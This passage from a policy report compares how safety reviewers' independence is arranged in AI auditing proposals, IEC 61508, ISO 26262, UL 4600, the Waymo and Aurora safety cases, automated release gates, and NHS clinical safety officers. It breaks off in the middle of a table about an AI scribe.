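Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the experiment in *Outsider Oversight* to argue that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also propose an oversight board that would set standards and could discipline auditors. Their account of the experiment is slightly imprecise, because they attribute the greater accuracy to who paid without mentioning the backchecks, and they describe the pool as government money. But they also cite evidence from elsewhere that car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones, and that supply-chain auditors are more lenient with sites they have inspected before.

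Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar design, based on the failure of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They want a law that makes AI companies pay into a fund. A separate administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators, and would set money aside for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor at the third of its four levels of assurance. It doesn't recommend a particular scheme, because it found little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

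Public appointment also has drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) accepts that it reduces conflicts of interest but warns that the extra bureaucracy may delay audits and limit their supply. Auditors in Gujarat offered to do more work than the new system needed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier models. Random assignment from such a small group could give an expert on deception a claim about biology to audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, but these also give the auditor and the client time to become friendly.

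Changing who pays also leaves the company in control of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, so an evaluator paid by a fund may still want to stay on good terms with them. Gujarat's plants had less control over access because the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but the researchers also suspected that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were avoiding audits. Assigning AI reviewers at random would require a legal duty for companies to give the chosen reviewer access, and a regulator prepared to enforce it.

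## Safety standards that grade independence by risk: IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

A company that builds a safety system usually picks its own reviewer, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. The engineering standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 limit that choice by requiring the reviewer to be more organisationally independent of the author when a failure could do more harm.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety systems that rely on electronics or software, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. In IEC 61508, a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, sets how reliably a safety function has to work. In ISO 26262, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, sets how strictly a company must guard against a fault. The ASIL depends on how badly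 the fault could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid harm.

Each SIL has a numerical target. For a system that acts only in an emergency, nobody may claim better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 demands. But some failures come from design mistakes, and the draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that these generally can't be quantified. It still lets a developer claim the target after meeting all the standard's requirements, so the claim depends on someone's judgement that the developer has met them.

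### Person, department, organisation

IEC 61508 calls the review a functional safety assessment. A late draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) gives assessors access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information. They must finish before the hazard is present, and they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. How independent they must be depends on the possible harm.

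| Worst consequence | SIL | Familiar design | New or complex design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

This table combines two tables that follow the same pattern. The independence required depends on the consequence for assessors of the hazard analysis, and later of installation and use, and on the SIL for assessors of the electronics and software. A SIL 2 function isn't necessarily one whose failure would kill one person. The last column applies when the developer has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is new, complex or unstandardised. A component that learns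 from data would usually meet several of these conditions.

The 1997 text of IEC 61508 strongly recommended the levels of independence, but a company could use a lower level if it recorded why. The 2010 edition, which is still in force, makes them minimum requirements, according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the automation company Yokogawa. Yokogawa calls the stricter option at SIL 2 and SIL 3 preferable. That is looser than the 1997 wording, under which the lower level is "not recommended" once the stricter one applies.

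An "independent organisation" need not be an outside firm. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which adapted the scheme for American mines, defines a third party to include a division or subsidiary of the same company, if its management and other resources are separate. The same reading appears in an answer from IEC's own guidance, which the sensor maker Omron reproduces in *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional*, along with the caveat that some companies may need outsiders even to supply an independent person. The maker of a SIL 4 system could therefore use its own employees as assessors, and the same board could control both their budget and the developers'.

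The assessors also lack full control over their own work. Under the 1997 text, both the assessors and the managers responsible for the work being assessed must approve the assessment plan. IEEE's managerial independence, by contrast, lets reviewers choose what to examine. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from an industry group called The 61508 Association, suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive reaction may need a "less critical, and more understanding and helpful approach". This is meant to keep people cooperating, but QinetiQ was too accommodating over the Nimrod. It was so even though it was a separate company from the aircraft's manufacturer and would probably have met IEC 61508's highest grade of independence.

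### I0 to I3

ISO 26262 calls its checks confirmation measures. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, from the Chinese car-technology site 42how, explains the three kinds. A confirmation review checks an important document, such as the safety case, against the standard. A functional safety audit checks whether the project followed its planned processes. A functional safety assessment judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective, so that the function is safe enough.

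Each measure has a grade of independence:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the measure. If it does, someone other than the author must do the checking.
- **I1:** the company must carry out the measure, and someone other than the author must do the checking.
- **I2:** the checker must also come from outside the author's team and have a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

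The 2018 edition assigns these grades to the main measures as follows.

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the safety plan | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety analyses | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
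| Functional safety assessment | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

As the first row shows, ISO 26262 requires an I3 reviewer for the hazard analysis at every ASIL. The hazard analysis sets the ASIL, which sets how much independence the later checks need. Without this rule, a team that rated its own hazard too low would also get a less independent reviewer. IEC 61508 has a weaker safeguard, in which the consequence of a failure determines how independent the hazard analysis's assessors must be, whatever SIL the team proposes.

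42how points out that the assessor can start from the results of the reviews and audits, assume that the team has put the safety measures in place, and concentrate on whether they are the right ones. This saves work, but an assessor who trusts a careless review also accepts its mistakes, as the Nimrod project team accepted BAE's by relying on QinetiQ.

### A braking function with a learned component

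Suppose a carmaker's new brake controller uses a neural network to estimate road grip from a camera and wheel sensors. If the estimate is badly wrong, the car may brake too weakly at speed. The carmaker gives this hazard the top rating on all three factors because people could die, the car is often at speed, and few drivers could avoid the crash, so the function is classed as ASIL D.

The brake department's engineers, including those who trained the network, may write the safety case, because the independence grades restrict only the people who check the work. The reviewer must meet I3, which means not reporting to the head of the brake department, depending on that department for staff or budget, or answering to anyone there who can approve the product's release. The reviewer could come from the carmaker's central safety office or an outside firm. The same requirements apply to the assessor.

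If the carmaker instead limits the network to small adjustments, almost any driver could make up for an error by pressing the pedal harder. The crash would be just as severe but easy for the driver to prevent, so the function drops to ASIL B. An engineer with the same boss as the author may now review the safety case, and the functional safety assessment is recommended rather than required. The review of the hazard analysis stays at I3, so someone outside the department still has to agree that drivers could compensate for an error.

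The network may be the same in both versions, and just as hard to understand. ISO 26262 grades independence by the possible harm, regardless of how difficult the safety case is to judge. IEC 61508 is better in this respect, because new technology can raise the independence required for a SIL 2 or SIL 3 function by a grade. However, the engineer at the next desk may understand the network better than anyone in the central safety office.

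### The agreement between carmaker and supplier

Carmakers buy many of their electronic systems from suppliers, who may buy parts from other firms. Part 8 of ISO 26262, first published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), sets requirements for "interfaces within distributed developments", meaning projects that several companies share. The central document is the development interface agreement, in which the carmaker and supplier name their safety managers, list what each side will do, and agree which documents they will exchange.

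The agreement is a responsibility matrix between companies. A matrix within one company relies on a shared manager to enforce it. Carmakers usually make the agreement part of the supply contract, so a supplier that skips a task may owe damages. The supplier also has to prove that it did the work. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, warns that "verbal statements are not enough" to show compliance.

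For the brake controller, part of the agreement might look like this, in RACI's letters.

| Task | Carmaker | Brake supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the hazard and set the ASIL | A, R | C |
| Train and test the network | C | A, R |
| Write the safety case for the controller | C | A, R |
| Write the safety case for the whole braking function | A, R | C |
| Arrange the functional safety assessment | A, R | C |

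The matrix looks complete because every row has one A, but the supplier buys its training images from a third firm that has not signed the agreement. That firm's staff have labelled wet cobblestones as dry. The supplier is accountable for the network, and so in principle for the data, but its contract with the data firm may cover only the number of images and the price, without mentioning an ASIL or giving the supplier the right to inspect the labelling.

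Testing may not reveal the error either. If the test images come from the same firm, with the same wrong labels, the network will pass. The carmaker will receive a good test report, and the I3 reviewer will find a safety case with evidence for every claim.

The 61508 Association finds that the most serious failings tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and wants assessors with enough breadth to notice what is missing. A reviewer who had worked with training data would ask where the labels came from. The companies could also give the data its own row, with the supplier accountable, and write a right to inspect the labelling into the data firm's contract. Some of the test images should come from another source.

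### New rules for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and would help with the cobblestones. It covers the data from specification and collection through labelling and checking. It also explains how to set safety requirements for a learned component, how to argue that the component meets them, and what to monitor once the cars are on the road. It works alongside ISO 26262, whose grades still determine who reviews what. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a quicker and more provisional document than a full standard. (UL 4600, a separate standard, covers the safety case for a driverless vehicle.)

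IEC 61508 has been slower to accommodate AI. Lundteigen (2026) states in the university text *Functional Safety* that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Her reasons are that training data specify a system's behaviour only implicitly, and that engineers cannot review what a network has learned as they would review ordinary code.

The 2025 draft of the third edition sorts AI software into three classes. The standard applies unchanged to the first class, and to the second with extra requirements from a companion specification. For the third class, the draft extends the idea of a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software. According to a note in the draft, a developer can show conformity through a safety case.

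The draft adds a binding annex on independence, which covers the engineers who verify and validate a system as well as its auditors and assessors. IEC's 2026 listing under the same title also includes more detailed competence requirements among the changes. The edition was still in development when voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

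### Competence, time and money

The grades are clear, and a company can check most of them against its organisation chart. They also stop a manager from choosing a direct subordinate to review the most dangerous systems. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies discover gaps in independence late in a project, when reporting lines are hard to change. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in emphasising the problem, but a rule that causes this inconvenience is having at least some effect.

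The 1997 text is vaguer about competence than about independence. It requires assessors to be competent, but puts the factors for judging this in an annex that is only informative. The factors are sensible and include knowledge of the technology and closer scrutiny of people's competence when a design is new. But no table makes the required expertise rise with the SIL, as the required independence does.

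The grades also don't set how long a reviewer should spend. According to Lundteigen, an assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare, followed by a day or two of visits and interviews. They spot-check the main documents rather than read everything. Sammarco and Fries link effort to risk in their version for mines. They strongly recommend yearly follow-up assessments at SIL 2 and SIL 3, with twice-yearly ones at SIL 3, and reviewers examine more of the safety documents as the level rises.

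ISO 26262's I3 and IEC 61508's "independent organisation" both require separate resources, which protects the reviewer's budget from the department under review. But the company still chooses and pays the reviewer. Hiring an outside firm may make the reviewer more dependent on the company, since the firm can lose a client. The Gujarat auditors also worked for separate firms, and many of them still reported false readings.

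### Whether independent checking finds more faults

The closest research is on independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks software during development. Slides from a NASA conference put the cost of such checking, together with quality assurance, at 5 to 10% of an IT project's budget, and cite several studies in which it returned two to ten times its cost. A 2008 NASA study reported returns of 1.5 to 12 times the cost, but its team could not find a common way to calculate them, and case studies that used the same method produced different results.

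NASA has also claimed a far higher return. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, examines a NASA document that credits independent verification with $1.6 billion in benefits. NASA got this figure by multiplying the $19 million it spent in 2006 by a supposed return of 83 to 1. At the ratios in the 2008 study, the same spending would have returned between about $29 million and $228 million. Even the lower figure would justify the expense, but the range is too wide to help much in deciding how much independence to pay for.

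Comparisons between projects with and without independent verifiers are few and small. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* described an early trial at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In 1984, Page and two colleagues reported on Goddard's comparison of two medium-sized projects that had independent verifiers with two similar earlier projects without them. They found that the verifiers had improved neither the process nor the software. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes a study of two development groups, only one of which had independent verifiers. With only two groups, nobody can separate the verifiers' effect from a difference in the groups' skill.

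NASA's ordinary records can't settle the question either, because the agency doesn't assign verifiers at random. Each year it picks the projects where failure is most likely and would do most damage, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a summary of a report by NASA's inspector general. Verifiers may find many faults in those projects because there are more to find. Grading by risk also depends on projects being assessed. An earlier inspector general's report, summarised in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), found that NASA had not made sure that all its software projects were assessed for the level of independent verification they needed.

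None of this work tests the steps between levels of independence in the two standards. It compares projects that had independent verifiers with projects that had none, or estimates the money saved. To compare I2 with I3, researchers would have to give the same safety cases, some with planted errors, to reviewers from another team (I2) and reviewers from another department (I3), then count the errors each group found. They would also need to match the reviewers' expertise and time, since either could matter more than the reporting line.

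## Driverless vehicles: how Waymo and Aurora divide, approve and update a safety case

ISO 26262 gives a hazard a lower rating if the driver could easily avoid the harm. A driverless taxi has no driver to avoid it, and its software keeps changing after the car is on the road. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 for such vehicles in April 2020. The standard covers the safety case and leaves the design of the car to the developer.

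### What UL 4600 asks for

Much of UL 4600 is a list of things a developer might forget, from a lightning strike on a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each item is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers can leave out what doesn't apply to their vehicle. UL states that the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or rules for deciding whether to release a product.

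Two groups check the case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) by Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's main technical contributor. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, so the closest review of the engineering comes from the less independent group.

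The independent assessor may also be an employee. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm, and Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019) called for an external assessment process in an earlier paper on the approach behind the draft standard. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only "the people in the room" know when the assessor signs off. A company doesn't have to publish its safety case or announce that it conforms to the standard.

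### Indicators that show when a claim has failed

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. Ride smoothness, for example, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

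Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting the pedestrians that one sensor missed. UL 4600 does not let a developer rely on lagging indicators alone.

A single bad event may not cross a threshold. Suppose a safety case allows one wrongful entry into a closed lane per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet drives 10 million kilometres a month (both figures are invented). Even if the claim is true, the chance of at least one such entry in a given month is about one in ten, so one entry is weak evidence against the claim. If entries are independent, the chance of three or more is about one in 6,500, so three would be a good reason to give up the claim.

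A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, add that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator. They suggest a second layer of monitors to check the first. If a crash happens without warning from any lower-level indicator, the developer learns that the set of indicators was inadequate, but only after the crash.

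Ratiu and colleagues want the operations, safety and development teams to have clearly defined responsibilities for finding the cause of a violation. The company can then correct the safety case, change the software or restrict the cars. Restrictions range from lowering the cars' speed to grounding the fleet. How quickly the company must act depends on the size of the fleet and the added risk.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

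Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described its safety case in two papers by its own staff. The first, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), explains how Waymo builds the case but does not include the case itself. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Below it, the case covers hazards from the car's hardware and computing, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service, including remote assistance and maintenance.

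Waymo tests each aspect of safety with a separate method, and each method has an acceptance criterion. The safety case must show that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. In one method, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start, and compare the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. For this method, the safety case must justify the choice of driver model as well as report the score.

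Waymo writes the arguments in ordinary language and sets them out in tables. One column is for limitations and another is for counter-arguments, where the writers have to state alternatives and why they rejected them. This partly addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint that people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe look only for supporting evidence. The columns help only if the writers enter serious objections.

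*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge a release, meaning a particular configuration of hardware and software for a particular deployment.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with those above the risk target |
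| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how much risk remains where one has not |
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that others start, against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
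| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows down |
| Rules of the road | Whether the car obeys traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Whether testing covers the situations most likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved each reported bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
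| Risk management | Whether staff are closing gaps in the requirements on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service and leads to action |

Waymo compares its predicted collisions with those of human drivers, but the paper gives no numerical targets, so readers cannot tell how much better the car has to be. Favarò and colleagues say that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

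### Who judges and who approves

Each method has an owner, who runs it, recommends its targets and writes a report on each new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the decision.

The Board can also limit what it approves by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, dividing that mileage between cities, or introducing the release in stages. It has no fixed formula for combining the twelve results, and no criterion formally outranks the others. But Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked deployment and have also restricted deployment already under way.

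A separate team, led by certified safety experts who did not develop the methods, writes the safety case. The methods' owners check that the team has described the methods correctly, and another internal reviewer then looks for bias. The separation is useful because people who did not develop a method are more likely to question its assumptions.

All these people work for Waymo, and the paper does not set out their reporting lines, so outsiders cannot tell whether the internal reviewer would meet ISO 26262's I3 level of independence. The owners also have a conflict of interest, because they recommend the targets for their own methods and then report whether the release has met them. The committee and the Board can overrule the owners but depend on them for much of their information.

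Waymo's safety case is an argument that the company's methods and governance, if staff apply them properly, will lead to safe releases. The Safety Board then decides whether a particular release is safe enough. A reviewer could therefore find the safety case convincing without having an opinion on the latest release.

### What the outside audits covered

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case programme in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read the policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. TÜV SÜD found that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure of safety cases.

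A second audit covered the remote staff who give a car information when it encounters something unusual. The auditors reviewed training and practice, spent several days on site, and confirmed that Waymo followed guidance from the same consortium. Waymo mentions no shortcomings in its account of the two audits.

These audits tested whether Waymo had a sound procedure and followed it. They are a good check against a failure like the Nimrod's, where the signatories had not read the reports. But Waymo does not claim that TÜV SÜD examined the twelve results for any release or judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This seems similar to the problem raised by Lord Cullen's witness, who complained that auditors chased paper trails.

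An earlier review examined the car more directly. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had validated its programme for dealing with emergency services. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes the announcement, which mentions closed-course tests of whether the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes.

### Aurora's framework

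Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Three of the five supporting claims are that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when a part breaks, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company keeps improving by resolving safety problems, and that it is trustworthy. The last claim is unusual because it makes the developer's management and safety culture part of what the case must prove.

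Engineers break each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them. Aurora's public framework shows the claims the company set out to prove, but not the evidence or the people who vouch for each claim. Outsiders therefore can't tell from it whether the right expert signed, or whether the signer was independent of the work.

Aurora announced that it had "closed" its safety case before it began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Closing the case meant the company judged it had enough evidence for the claims that applied to that operation. It did not mean that a regulator had approved the case or that the case would stay closed. A new route, or a change in the weather the trucks are allowed to drive in, adds claims that the old evidence may not support.

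Within weeks PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, though it maintained that the truck did not need one. It was not PACCAR's job to approve the safety case, but as the supplier it could get the operation changed. No one could have learned of this influence from Aurora's list of claims.

### Waymo's freeway trouble in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

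The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was Waymo's second freeway pause that year. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company was evaluating the cars' performance and would keep testing with trained specialists.

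The facts above are disclosed. The table below lists the parts of the safety case that the events affect, as inferred from Waymo's 2025 paper. It does not describe what Waymo did internally.

| Part of the case | Why the events matter | Who should reopen it first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Cars entered closed lanes, and one tried to pass a traffic break | The method's owner |
| Verification and risk management | Either no requirement covered these situations, or the tests missed a failure to meet it | The owners of both methods |
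| High severity and vulnerable road users | Freeway work zones can put people on foot close to fast traffic | The owners of both methods |
| Field safety | Incidents recurred until a regulator intervened | The field safety owner, with staff independent of the method |
| The argument that the process is sound | The process approved a freeway service that had to stop | The safety case team and its internal reviewer |

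After that, the steering committee would need to draft a new recommendation and the Safety Board would need to decide whether to include freeways in the approved operating conditions. In California, the DMV must also lift its restriction. Its order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so Waymo's Safety Board can decide when to resume freeway driving in those cities unless another regulator intervenes.

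The claim about predicted collisions may still hold. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and that in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it does not make driving into a work zone acceptable. An average over millions of ordinary miles can hide a rare situation the car handles badly, which is why Favarò and colleagues want to judge single events as well as rates.

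Errors shared across a fleet also make the statistics harder to interpret. According to Fortune, several cars entered the same construction closure. Cars that run the same software and encounter the same cones will tend to make the same mistake, so these entries are not independent, although the earlier calculation assumed they were. They are closer to one error repeated several times, which makes them weaker evidence of how often the software mishandles such closures. But the repetition also means that one such closure can endanger people many times in a night.

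TÜV SÜD's test of officers' instructions should also be reviewed. The traffic break may show that Waymo or its readers drew too broad a conclusion from the test, and that belongs in the safety case's column for limitations. The break does not prove the test was wrong, because an officer signaling on a closed course is a different problem from patrol cars slowing a freeway.

Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, before the order, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that two more recalls had followed by the end of November, and that one of them had no fix yet.

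In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that "absence of unreasonable risk" only means that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to recall, and that acceptable safety requires more. If he is right, a safety recall contradicts even this modest top claim for the recalled version. The repaired software is a new configuration and needs its own approval under Waymo's process. Until a fix exists, the Board can restrict the cars or accept the risk, and it should record which it chose.

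### Dynamic safety cases and automated gates

An AI company may change its models and tools faster than a committee can rewrite the safety case. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated way to revise it. The system combines indicators borrowed from UL 4600 with arguments that software can check for consistency. When new evidence crosses a threshold, the system identifies the affected claims so that people can revise them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They stress that the initial argument still has to be right, especially for severe risks.

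The indicators are harder to choose for frontier AI than for cars. Waymo can count minor collisions over millions of miles, but the company with the hypothetical AI assistant can't do the same with biological attacks. It needs leading indicators, such as a model's score when it uses a newly released tool, and these are useful only if they track the danger.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) goes further and replaces human approval of routine changes with an automated gate. Each safety claim becomes a small machine-readable record containing the property, the metric, the result, the test conditions, a link to the evidence, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. Rules combine the records as engineers assemble the system, and the gate blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

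Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 95%. Engineers add 2,000 documents from a source that scores 80%. The software takes the weighted average and records 92% for the new collection without retesting it. In use, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The system alerts the engineers because the policy requires a rate below 3%, and it restores the previous version because the rate is also above 4%.

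Both automatic steps can go wrong. The 92% is a fair estimate of the documents' accuracy, but users may not consult them all equally often. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the accuracy they experience is closer to 87.5%. Zhao also attributes the rise in errors to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The previous version would get the same questions and might do no better. A reviewer who asked why the error rate had risen would probably notice this, but the gate only compares the rate with a threshold.

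An automated gate still depends on human judgement, because someone has to choose the metrics, the thresholds and the rules for combining them. People make these choices in advance, when nobody may know what the next release will look like. An independent reviewer should therefore examine the choices and control who can change or override them, because the gate offers little protection if the development team can lower a threshold the night before a release.

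Even so, a gate can be stricter than a tired committee. A rule that blocked approval while any catastrophic hazard was unclassified would have stopped BAE's handover of the Nimrod safety case. But it would have accepted the project team's later classification of the duct fire as "Tolerable", and only someone who knew the aircraft could have objected to that.

Zhao allows for such cases with an "expert-signed attestation", a signed review that must be present before the gate opens. The proposal doesn't say how independent the expert must be. Frequent releases also make the requirement hard to meet in practice. If a company releases a new version every week, the expert must either review each one or state which changes the old signature still covers. A sensible compromise is to let software withdraw a release by itself, but require a person to approve any release that adds a serious risk.

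Waymo's Board uses holistic judgement, so it can respond to a danger that no metric captures, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was consistent or gave way to commercial pressure. Anyone with access to the policy can check a decision made by Zhao's gate, but the gate doesn't account for anything the policy leaves out.

### Companies that choose their reviewers and publish little

The main criticism of these safety cases is that the developers select the reviewers and keep most of the argument private. UL 4600 permits both. The panel that approved the standard included Aurora, Uber and the robotaxi developer Argo AI, but also the US Department of Transportation, an insurer and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Waymo went further in 2021, when it proposed in comments to the federal road safety regulator that manufacturers should begin by certifying their own safety cases.

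Waymo replies that the full case contains sensitive business information, and that companies normally share such cases with regulators. Favarò and colleagues add that publishing the method lets other experts criticise it and reduces the suspicion that a company reports only good news. Waymo also hopes its twelve criteria will help an industry that has no agreed way to decide when a car is ready (Waymo, 2025).

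The reply is partly convincing, because details of a car's weaknesses could help an attacker, and Waymo has explained its process in more detail than UL 4600 requires. But Waymo doesn't need to keep secret everything it withholds. It could publish the full audit reports, including any criticisms, and the thresholds at which it would stop a service. If it had published a threshold for entering construction zones, the public could have checked whether the cars crossed it before the DMV stepped in.

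## Digital health in the English NHS: the clinician who signs the safety case

At Waymo, the safety case goes through a committee and a board before the decision to release. England's National Health Service (NHS) relies more on one person, a clinician who signs the safety case for the software. Most software needs two safety cases, under two national standards. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses it.

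Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Each requires the organisation to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and the controls for each. The organisation must also produce a clinical safety case report, which summarises the safety case. The maker can give every customer the same safety case, but each customer has to write its own because staff, patients and record systems differ between hospitals.

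Only the user can control certain risks. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the maker must tell the customer about these risks, and the customer must then assess the controls and put them in place. Carmakers and their suppliers divide work in a similar way, but by contract.

### What the officer signs

The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, puts the training at 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that officers complete alone.

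Sources differ on what the clinician's signature means. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a 2026 consultation, calls it "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide from a specialist consultancy, describes a narrower duty, in which the officer signs the documents and makes sure that the organisation had a suitable safety process and followed it. It adds that the officer is not personally accountable for safety, because top management is. If the software later harms a patient, the officer's sign-off was wrong under NHS England's description but may still have been right under Safehand's.

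Neither standard has anything like ISO 26262's grades of independence, so the officer can belong to the product team and report to an executive who wants to launch the product. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 3* (2025) criticises the lack of any requirement for someone other than the officer to govern the safety process. Some organisations add their own oversight. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, the Digital Transformation Group oversees the system for managing clinical risk, though judging by its name, the group presumably also wants the technology to go ahead.

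Oskrochi compares the clinical safety officer to a data protection officer, who also has to challenge senior people at awkward moments. But data protection law requires that officer to report to the highest level of management and forbids the employer from dismissing them for doing the job, while the clinical safety standards offer no such protection.

The maker's officer is therefore closer to an author who vouches for the work than to an independent reviewer. The hospital's officer is better placed to review the maker's case because they work for the hospital, and its patients will bear the risk, although the hospital may already have decided to buy the system.

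### An AI scribe in two safety cases

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the clinical note and often a letter. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells a hospital to appoint an officer, ask for the maker's safety case report and complete its own. This table applies the guidance to four hazards in an imagined outpatient clinic.

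| Hazard | Maker's case | Hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
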